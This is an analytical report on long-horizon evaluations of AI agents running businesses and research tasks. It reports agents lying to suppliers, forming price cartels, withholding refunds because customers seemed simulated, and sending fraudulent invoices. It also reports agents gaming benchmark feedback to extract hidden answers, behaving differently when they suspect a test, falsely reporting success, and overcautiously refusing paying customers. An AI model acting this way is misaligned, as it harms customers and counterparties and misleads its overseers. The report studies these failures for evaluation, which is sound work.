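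A daily record needs a baseline because difficulty changes during the year. Fewer people buy cold drinks in February, and a good supplier may close in May. An evaluator could run a simple program through the same simulated year, restocking the same products at fixed prices, and divide the agent's daily sales by the program's. If that ratio fell, the season wouldn't be the cause. Rerunning the agent from day 300 with an empty context would then help show whether the long history caused the decline.

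Training can also change a model's business skill without changing its endurance. Petersson reported that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, a result so surprising that Andon Labs at first suspected a fault in the benchmark. Petersson linked the drop to Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of training meant to develop business skills. If that is the reason, the lower balance is not evidence that Opus 4.8 was worse at long runs.

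### Costs that arrive weeks later

Balances are most misleading when the cost of a decision comes long after the benefit. Suppose an agent switches to a cheaper supplier on day 40 and the goods turn out to be faulty. Its profits rise at once, but refunds begin on day 55. A daily record makes day 40 look like a success and day 55 like a sudden decline, although the agent's only bad decision was on day 40. To judge the agent fairly, an evaluator has to count each refund against the day the agent ordered the faulty goods.

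*MerchantBench*, from July 2026, concentrates on this problem. Agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, using 26 tools and data on 98,843 real products. They get news about suppliers promptly, but refunds, bad reviews and penalties come later, so they have to track individual orders and revisit decisions that seemed fine at the time. In Vending-Bench, the agent learns every morning what sold the day before, and late complaints are only one of several complications.

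Eight models ran the shop in two harnesses, for 48 runs in total, or three per combination if evenly divided. The best combination reached 27.3% of the human participants' average final net assets. Some agents gradually stopped acting, and others attended to fewer and fewer parts of the business. Agents also failed to respond to delayed feedback, or wrote a wrong assumption into their memory and then relied on it.

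The first of those failures looks like the fall in tool use in the original Vending-Bench. Delayed feedback adds another difficulty, because the order may have dropped out of the context by the time a refund arrives. An agent that doesn't look up the order will see a loss with no apparent cause. MerchantBench has a firmer human comparison than Vending-Bench 2, whose $63,000 is only an estimate. But a gap in final assets again reflects both knowledge of retail and endurance, so people who choose products better would beat the agents even if no agent ever slowed down.

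### Invented quotes and price cartels

Models earn some of the money on the leaderboard by lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes honest memory errors, which are common.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for but not received, and the new supplier matched the false price. If the machine sold sodas at $2.50, this lie would raise the profit on each can by 30%, from $1.15 to $1.50. In another run, Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had really paid by about a fifth and presented them as its last distributor's prices.

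GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had fabricated supplier bids while setting its record in the summer.

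A model can score well without lying. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in September, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Opus 5.5 lied and finished well behind it. But two models with equal balances may differ greatly in commercial ability if one of them invented competing quotes. How much lying helps also depends on how gullible the simulated suppliers are, and a human wholesaler might ask to see the competing quote.

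Researchers could measure the effect by repeating the runs with suppliers that check such claims, or with an instruction not to mislead anyone. The first method is probably better, because the second tests obedience as well as bargaining.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut one another, trade or cooperate, and each is scored on its own balance. In four games between the new models in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930, all less than they had earned alone. Each agent's balance depends on the other players, so balances from different line-ups aren't comparable.

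Agents in the Arena also have an incentive to fix prices, because a cartel can raise every member's balance at the customers' expense. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. An evaluator who looked only at the balances might count a successful cartel as good management.

### A model that had read the paper

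Claude Fable 5.2 finished the year with $9,628, which put it twelfth in November. According to 新智元's summary of a post by Andon Labs, the model remembered the Vending-Bench paper, including that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier closed and a test question when a customer complained. It was partly right, since the rules of Vending-Bench 2 include unreliable suppliers and demands for refunds.

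This is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A long run gives a model more chances to notice clues, such as an oddly timed bankruptcy. Evaluation awareness can also be mistaken for degradation. If an agent works normally until June, then begins to suspect a test and stops taking risks, its sales record will look like that of an agent that has lost track of its business.

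Andon Labs considered caution only part of the reason for Fable 5.2's poor result, and the size of its effect on the score is unclear. The model placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. If others pay $1.00 for an item that sells at $2.50, paying $1.40 cuts the profit per item by 27%. The model also had trouble with its memory.

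Fable 5.2's result is better than its rank suggests. The same balance would have placed sixth in late September, and it is 78% higher than the $5,422 balance of Fable 5.1, the previous model in the series. Knowing the sales formula could even have helped Fable 5.2 set its prices.

Awareness of the simulation can also make a model behave worse. In an example from Petersson's talk, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a broader habit of finding excuses for misconduct. Withholding a refund for this reason raises the agent's balance, but doesn't show how it would treat a real customer.

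Outside Vending-Bench, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The post calls the work tentative and reports this comparison for only one task.

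*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which investigators examined the model's internal states. In 43% of the records, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse outside a test.

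Andon Labs could adapt peralice's method by adding a similar line to half of its year-long runs. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because a model like Fable 5.2 becomes suspicious even without the line. It would also help to record the day an agent first mentions a test and compare its orders and refunds before and after, though this would miss suspicions the agent never writes down.

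Andon Labs also runs trials with real customers and real money, such as *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where an agent would be wrong to suspect that the business is simulated. Petersson points out that nobody can repeat these trials under the same conditions. Petersson's team has therefore begun to copy real situations into simulations and replay them. One came from a radio station run by an agent, which had played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. An agent that starts from a real history should have less reason to suspect a test, at least until the simulated part begins to look odd.

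## Businesses run by agents with real money

In a simulated shop, the researchers decide how customers behave. Andon Labs also lets agents run businesses with real customers, and in December 2026 it published Make Me a Million-Bench, a comparison of three models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours, and all fifteen companies lost money.

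### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) describes agents that had to think up their own businesses. One sold funeral programmes printed the same day, and another sold builders the energy reports they need for permits. Each company had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and agents could start other agents to help. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales. They had to give refunds readily, deliver within 24 hours, and offer something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

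Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for human help and that the other models gave a person tasks that Neon did itself. Perhaps the person did chores for the companies without advising them.

Andon Labs lists the result of every company, and Faisal gives the revenue:

| Model | Loss of each company | Average loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
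| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 | $128 |

Fable's five companies lost a total of $1,013, an average of $203 each. Adding revenue back to the losses gives average spending per company of $342 for Fable, $282 for Neon and $89 for Astra. Astra earned nothing, so its loss equals its spending, and it came first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have finished with $0, ahead of all three.

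Astra was cautious in other ways too. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and it read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who were ready to pay. Faisal quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought Astra reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data.

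Over 77 hours, the pessimism was justified, since Fable earned back only 41 cents of each dollar it spent. But Fable may have been fairly close to breaking even. All twelve sales came through Google Ads. Of the people who clicked on Fable's ads, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for typical campaigns run by people. At 4%, with the same prices and costs, Fable would have made about 26 sales instead of 11 and lost less than $15 per company. (That 4% is also the nearest thing to a human comparison, because no person ran a company under the same rules.)

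Astra's lead over Fable could easily be luck. The lead averages $113 per company, about 1.3 times its standard error. Without the funeral company, Fable's average loss would drop to about $128.

The published losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which can be much larger than the agents' other spending. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial in which seven agents spent about $2,800 on computing and $360 on real-world purchases. Computing averaged about $400 per agent, more than three times the gap between Astra and Fable, so including it could change the ranking.

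### Activity that profit doesn't show

Although seventy-seven hours is a long time for an agent to keep working, it gives a new company little time to find customers. A company pays for its website and first advertisements before it gets repeat orders and recommendations, so a loss after three days is normal. Several of the fifteen were also selling things for Christmas, so their sales are a poor guide to the rest of the year.

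As in Vending-Bench, the final figures can't show whether an agent slowed down. Fable's 11 sales might have come at a steady pace or all on the first day. No single company made more than four sales, so even the exact time of each sale would reveal little about a trend.

In the Bottleneck Labs trial, seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. The activity records show that almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the run, and one, running on a model called Muse, slept for more than 40 hours without a break. An evaluator could not have learned this from the agents' balances alone. An agent that has nothing to do until a customer replies saves money by sleeping, so an evaluator has to know what, if anything, the agent was waiting for before counting the sleep as a failure.

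An agent can also stay busy without making much progress. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour trial in which the agent took over a small iPhone app with 61 users. The agent made 1,129 tool calls, about 47 an hour, and processed 320.7 million input tokens. It first made several useful code changes, then spent most of the day searching repeatedly for a way to reach customers. The app ended the trial with 66 users and no new revenue.

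To find out whether an agent's work held up in Make Me a Million-Bench, an evaluator would need a log of every action with its time, token count and result. The log should also show what the agent was waiting for during each pause, whether repeated actions produced anything new, and how long people took to answer requests such as Astra's 21, since that delay isn't the agent's fault. The most useful measure might be the time from each customer's email to a correct reply. Customers' questions are probably about as hard on the third day as on the first, so slower replies or more wrong answers over time would suggest that the agent's work was getting worse.

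The funeral company had the highest revenue of the fifteen companies, $338 from two sales, but also the largest loss, $503. At that rate, its remaining $497 would have lasted about three more days. Astra's average company could have continued for another month without selling anything.

### Months in an office and a café

Some agents have run real businesses for much longer. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which an agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes a real shop as a logical next step after Vending-Bench. It says that models' economic usefulness is limited by how well they can work for days or weeks without human intervention.

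Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) gives early results from seven vending machines that the company had installed in the offices of AI companies and similar firms by August 2025. The agents running the machines used six different models and had sold more than $14,000 of goods. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, described the later phase at Anthropic to Fortune (2026) much more favourably. Petersson said that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and after a year doubted that people could do much better. This is a founder's judgement of the company's own project, and a published profit record would be stronger evidence. If Andon Labs switched to better models during that time, the improvement is also weak evidence of how well one agent holds up. Fortune describes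 the idea as a business with no human input, but people intervened regularly in 2025.

An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, has managed the Andon Café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026, while human baristas make the coffee. Mona, by contrast, began well. It turned the lease into a list of urgent tasks, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports over $4,000 of revenue in the first 14 days, or about $290 a day. Mona also sold 300 coffees for $952 to a customer who wanted to give them away, and sold the right to name a pastry for three months for $317. If the $4,000 includes both deals, they made up nearly a third of it.

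Later in the spring, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had made $5,700 in total sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs, so the low balance wasn't yet a sign of bad management. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Even at $10 per purchase, the café would take in under $100 on such a day.

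The café's sales fell sharply, but this isn't clear evidence that the agent's performance degraded. Many early customers came because a café run by an AI amused them, and that attraction wears off. A test that ended after two weeks would have made Mona look like a success, while someone who saw only the November results might blame the agent for a fall that a human manager would also have faced.

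### Bad judgement and lost memory

Some of the worst mistakes in these businesses were single decisions that had little to do with how long the agent had been running. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the café, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs in its first week of stocking up, although the café has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mistakes this early show a lack of common sense about kitchens rather than a decline over time.

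Other failures took time to develop. Mona repeatedly ordered too much of some goods, and sometimes ordered too much bread or none. Futurism reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on earlier ones dropping out of the context window. At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna wrote a policy on lateness but didn't apply it until reminded. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that a worker was late to 17 of 23 shifts before Luna dismissed them, and that somebody first had to remind Luna of its own rules. Luna acted on the policy once reminded, so it had probably forgotten the rule rather than decided to ignore it.

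The vending machine agents also lost information over time. They sometimes gave customers false details about special orders because the facts no longer fitted in the context window or because they failed to look them up. They usually apologised when a customer pointed out the error.

A stranger problem was what Andon Labs calls escalation, in which the agents' language tended to grow more dramatic as they read their own and each other's messages. In one case, customers were waiting for refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could pay, and the staff were slow to respond. After what it counted as just over 30 minutes, the agent acting as chief executive wrote of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filled its records with useless notes and tasks. In extreme cases, escalation kept agents from using their tools efficiently. This resembles the meltdowns in Vending-Bench, and self-conditioning may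 be part of the cause. However, the hierarchy among the agents stayed stable over months of working together, and no agent below the chief executive tried to overrule it.

The most expensive mistake is harder to classify. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer bought $50,000 of credit at the same rate, and the agent let them pay the $1,000 price out of that credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. After someone asked whether the offer made financial sense, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

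This decision may have stemmed from an earlier exchange, in which a customer persuaded the agent to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message. Andon Labs thinks the agent put raising these scores ahead of profit. Every message then added another example of the wrong goal to the agent's context, as in the goal-drift experiments. Andon Labs also found that reminding agents of their profit goal kept them pursuing it. Sending the same request for credit to a new agent with an empty context would help show whether this history or poor judgement led to the decision.

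### Realism and repeatability

The designer of a simulation probably wouldn't have included a customer who pays for store credit with the same store credit. Such events happen in real businesses without anyone having to imagine them, and agents that deal with real people have less reason to suspect a test. These agents can also do real harm. In Bottleneck Labs' seven-model trial, an agent running on Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, though Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices. Willison objects to experiments like the café because they involve people who never agreed to take part.

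The customers weren't always typical, though, because the vending machines stood in the offices of AI companies, where people tried to trick the agents several times on most days. Andon Labs accepts that this may make the setting less realistic, but considers it a cheap way to find safety problems. Its human reviewers also blocked at least one email, in which an agent tried to ask MIT about licensing algorithms on behalf of a vending machine business. Such checks protect outsiders, but they also prevent the trial from showing everything the agent would have done alone.

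The main disadvantage of a real trial compared with a simulation is that it can't be repeated under the same conditions. Andon Labs can run a model through the same simulated year five times, but it can't reopen the Stockholm café in the same April with a different model. Make Me a Million-Bench controls some of the conditions by giving every company the same money, tools, rules and starting date, but a funeral printer and a Santa service face different markets. If companies continued to vary as much as these fifteen did, Andon Labs would need about 24 companies per model for an 80% chance of confirming a gap as large as the one between Astra and Fable.

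Even a single café could provide a fair test of degradation. On day 60, say, an evaluator could start a second copy of the agent with the same model, files and stock list but an empty context window, and pass every new message to both. The evaluator would send out only the original agent's replies and orders. Both would deal with the same customers on the same day, so if the new copy regularly proposed better orders, the original agent's long history would be the likely cause. The method can only compare one decision at a time, because the copy's orders never take effect.

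## Research and engineering tasks with hours or days to spend

An evaluator can give a hundred agents the same slow program and ask each one to speed it up, whereas Andon Labs can't reopen the Stockholm café with a new agent. The score can keep rising as long as the agent finds improvements, so the evaluator can see how much each extra hour adds. A score-against-budget curve plots the best score so far against the time, tokens or money the agent has used. If an agent cuts a program's running time from 60 seconds to 30 in one hour, to 20 in four hours and to 19 in eight, the curve rises steeply and then flattens.

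Because the curve shows the best score so far, it can never fall. An agent that breaks its program in hour five keeps its score from hour four. A flat stretch could mean that the agent has stopped finding improvements or that its work is getting worse. To tell these apart, the evaluator also has to score the unfinished work at regular intervals.

### Agents against experts on RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare agents with people on machine-learning research. Each of its seven tasks has a starting solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution, which scores 1. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

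Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on how much time they had. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, split over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientists' requests to agents, attributes the reversal to people gaining more from extra time. An expert may need an hour to understand the code, while an agent can start editing within minutes.

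The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview with Neev Parikh of METR, places Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts at eight hours. The models did much better when METR ran several independent attempts and kept the best, but still not as well as the top experts.

The test has little room left to measure improvement in later models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's run logs, lists pass rates of 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These results are pass-or-fail, so they don't show whether the newer models also make better use of extra hours.

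*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts on eight research tasks. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip. The expert or model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, needing about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval for the 17-hour estimate is wide, from 9 to 35 hours.

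Newer models also keep improving their solutions for longer. Claude Fable 5.1 improved its chosen solution after hour 30 in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 mostly kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

The agents had a clear score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

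### One long attempt or many short ones

Several short attempts can beat one long attempt simply because their scores vary. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give the example of five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run picked at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two scores 7.1, and the best of all five scores 9. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N runs is

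μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is about 0.56 for two runs, 1.27 for six and 2.5 for a hundred. Extra hours are worth more than extra attempts only if they raise the mean by more than σ × a_N.

Weaker agents often don't benefit from extra time. On one machine-learning task, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. The standard deviation was about 12 points, so the better of two six-hour runs should score around 59. Doing two six-hour runs and keeping the better result would therefore gain about ten times as much as extending one run to 12 hours.

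*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, found instead that a stronger model did better in one long run than in several short ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. Restarting helps an agent that stalls early, but it discards the work of an agent that is still making progress.

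Keeping the best attempt also requires a reliable way to recognise it. Picking the best of ten business plans is harder to automate than picking the fastest of ten programs. If the score depends partly on luck, the highest-scoring attempt may just be the luckiest. While ByteDance's researchers were developing a task based on the game NetHack, an agent noticed that luck affected its score and removed a fixed random seed to make its results vary more. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, and its average was 484.

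Each additional attempt also tends to add less. Across the 12 tasks that Wang and colleagues used, 20 separate agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes, beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. Teamwork made less difference in *Avalon-M1* (2026), where groups of agents averaged 0.192 and 0.198 on 49 of ByteDance's tasks and a single agent averaged 0.185.

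### Why a curve goes flat

Suppose an agent has eight hours to speed up a program, and its score reaches 60 in hour three and stays there. The same flat line can have very different causes:

| Cause | What the record of the run shows | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| The program can't get much faster | The best known solution also scores about 60 | None |
| The agent keeps retrying failed ideas | Similar changes with similar results | Little, unless it finds a new idea |
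| The context window is full | The harness has started to cut or summarise the history | Little, unless the harness keeps the right information |
| The token budget ran out in hour three | The agent stopped in the middle of its work | The score rises |

Rerunning the task with a larger budget identifies the last cause. If the score still stops at 60, the evaluator can give the unfinished program to new agents with empty context windows. If several of them improve it, further progress was possible and something about the first agent's history was holding it back. Giving some of the new agents a list of the ideas that failed would help show whether the first agent was stuck on the same approach or had lost information.

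A known ceiling makes all of this easier. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, converts a raw score r to

(r − b) / (c − b)

where b is the score of a baseline and c is an estimate of the best that current technology can achieve. If b is 20 and c is 80, an agent that levels off at 77 has covered 95% of the distance and has probably reached the limit of the task. One that levels off at 35 has covered only 25%. The estimates can be wrong, though. Some of the ceilings may be out of reach, and agents may beat others.

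Raising one limit can also cause runs to reach another. In the programming-contest runs of *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the main limit was money, but 48 runs with a larger budget ended early because of context-window limits. The researchers scored the best solution each run had found by then. From those scores alone, a reader might have concluded that the extra money was useless.

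### Twelve hours with feedback

ByteDance built EdgeBench to find out whether agents learn during a run. It has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimisation, 19 in office work, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. The experts who worked on the tasks recorded an average of 57 hours per task.

An agent can test its work freely in its own workspace. It can also submit the work to a judge, a separate program that runs hidden tests and returns a score or a description of what went wrong. The harness also scores the work at regular intervals without telling the agent. If an agent tries to stop early, the harness sends it back to work, so the test doesn't measure whether agents know when to stop.

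Each of five models had three runs per task. These are the average best scores so far, out of 100:

| Hours | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
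| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

No model had stopped improving by hour 12, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro had come close, with a gain of 0.1 points in the last two hours. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours two and four and only 0.4 between hours ten and twelve. ByteDance's researchers fitted each model's average with the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of one hour and a β of 0.8, an agent would score 38 after two hours, 53 after twelve and 58 after seventy-two.

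When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted scores over the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. It also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks. They call the curve a scaling law and derive it from a model in which each solved part of a task helps to unlock others. The fit is weak evidence for that explanation, because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well, and an average of best-so-far scores over many tasks will usually be smooth. The curve's ceiling is estimated from a limited period, so a longer run could exceed it.

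Single runs are much less regular. In one, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. After four hours, the score had stalled at about 52. The agent then worked out that its model of the two black holes was the main weakness. Within an hour the score was nearly 60, and it ended at 67. An evaluator who stopped the run at four hours would have mistaken a temporary stall for the agent's limit.

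### Slower gains and tired agents

Gains can slow without the agent getting worse, since an agent usually makes the easiest improvements first. ByteDance's other experiments give some idea of whether the long history also slowed the agents down.

On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context window of one million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. If the smaller window had hurt performance more as the run went on, the gap should have grown.

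In another experiment, a new copy replaced the agent at least every two hours, keeping the files and a page of progress notes but starting with an empty context. Over 14 tasks, this raised GPT-5.5's average score from 42.6 to 43.4 and GPT-5.4's from 26.1 to 27.6, so a long history probably wasn't the main obstacle. The evidence isn't strong, because results for single tasks varied widely and a new copy also loses information that might have helped.

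In the 17-task comparison, one long run beat six short ones by 6.9 points. Much of that gap may come from what the agent had saved rather than from what it remembered, since fresh copies with the files and notes did as well as a continuous run. ByteDance's researchers take the gap as evidence that agents learn from experience, but an agent that learned nothing would still benefit from keeping a half-finished program.

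Two other effects can distort the curves. GPT-5.4 had many more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after hour six, which may explain some of its slowdown. Feedback can also help an agent cheat. During development, an agent assigned to simulate fluid flow used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from its reported errors. It scored a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.165 for the best honest solution. ByteDance revised or removed the tasks where it found such tricks, but a rising curve on any test with detailed feedback needs the same check.

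### Ninety minutes in a terminal

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (LHTB; Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) has a much shorter time limit, 90 minutes, but gives more detail about unfinished work. It tested 17 models on 46 tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or reproducing an experiment, which the models carried out by typing commands. Nearly all the models used Terminus-2, a harness that provides a single terminal session.

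Each task has several parts, and the total score R is their weighted average:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here r is the score for a part, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. An agent that scores 1, 1, 0.6 and 0 on four equally weighted parts gets an R of 0.65. A task counts as solved if R is at least 0.95.

Of the 782 runs, 50 solved the task, 241 made almost no progress, and the other 491 earned partial credit. The top score in July was 15.2%, or 7 of the 46 tasks. A revision in October added Grok 4.5, which solved 13 tasks, or 28.3%.

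Most unsolved runs ran out of time. In a breakdown of 660 of them, 518 reached the limit while the agent was still working, and in 124 the agent stopped by itself. (The breakdown leaves out 72 of the 732 unsolved runs. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol together failed exactly 72, so it probably predates their results.) The runs that timed out had an average score between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, so most weren't close to finishing. But in 14 runs, the agent was close when it stopped voluntarily, with a score of at least 0.75.

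The scores depend on the time and step limits. *T1* used the same tasks and harness but allowed at most one hour and 60 steps, whereas runs in Li and colleagues' tests averaged 239 steps.

### What three hours changed

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) doubled the time to three hours and scored the work every 30 minutes. It also corrected faults in the original tasks and added 31 new tasks. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program produces and has to write a program that behaves the same way. If an agent says it has finished, the harness checks the work and resumes the run if the work fails the check.

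GPT-6 Astra came first with 37 of the 77 tasks (48.1%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 32 (41.6%) and Kimi K3 with 17 (22.1%). The rise from 28.3% to 48.1% comes largely from the new tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of the 30 reconstruction tasks but only 13 of the other 47, nearly all of which are the original ones. Grok 4.5 had already solved 13 of the original 46 in half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did improve, from 7 of 46 to 14 of 47, but corrections to the tasks may have helped as well as the extra time.

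Models differed greatly in how they used the extra time. GPT-6 Astra found 34 of its 36 timed solutions in the first hour. Across all models, 42% of solutions came after the first hour and 21% after the second. Hunyuan hy4 came fourth overall but would have been ninth after one hour. It typically solved a task in 58 steps, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but each step took well over two minutes. Scores under a time limit therefore depend partly on how fast a company serves its model.

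The regular checks also show that agents on these tasks are much more likely to run out of time than to undo their own work. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can spoil a good position. Far more runs improved, with 267 of the 693 runs that had a score at 30 minutes gaining more than 0.05 afterwards. Even among runs that never solved their task, every model's average score was higher after three hours than after one.

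The agents are bad at judging when they have finished. GPT-6 Astra typically first reported success after seven minutes, and it reported success an average of 24 times in each run that never passed. Across all models, 92% of reports of success came from runs that never passed.

### What long evaluations cost

The cost of testing a model is roughly

tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token

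GPT-6 Astra used an average of 39.4 million tokens per task on LHTB 2.0, at about $10 per million. One run of each of the 77 tasks therefore cost about $30,600, compared with $285 for Hunyuan hy4. One run per task for all 15 models cost about $56,000, compared with about $8,400 for the 17 models in the original 90-minute test. These are estimates at full list prices, and discounts for text the model has already processed could lower them a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn cut one part of their costs about fivefold by making better use of such discounts.

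Each hour costs more than the one before because the harness resends the growing conversation at every step. If all steps were the same size, the three hours would account for 11%, 33% and 56% of the cost; the actual shares were 18%, 31% and 51%. The first hour produced 58% of the solutions and the third 21%, so a solution cost about $90 in the first hour and $708 in the third.

High costs lead evaluators to use few tasks and few runs, which makes the results imprecise. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 37 of 77 tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 59%. It succeeded on five more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many tasks, which would cost about $122,000 for this one model.

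Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones. If an agent always solves some tasks and always fails the others, repeating them gives no new information. TasteVal ran each model six times on each task, but most of the uncertainty came from having only eight tasks, because results differed so much between them. Adding tasks is expensive because each one needs experts. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary and computing, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the human results cost about $219,000.

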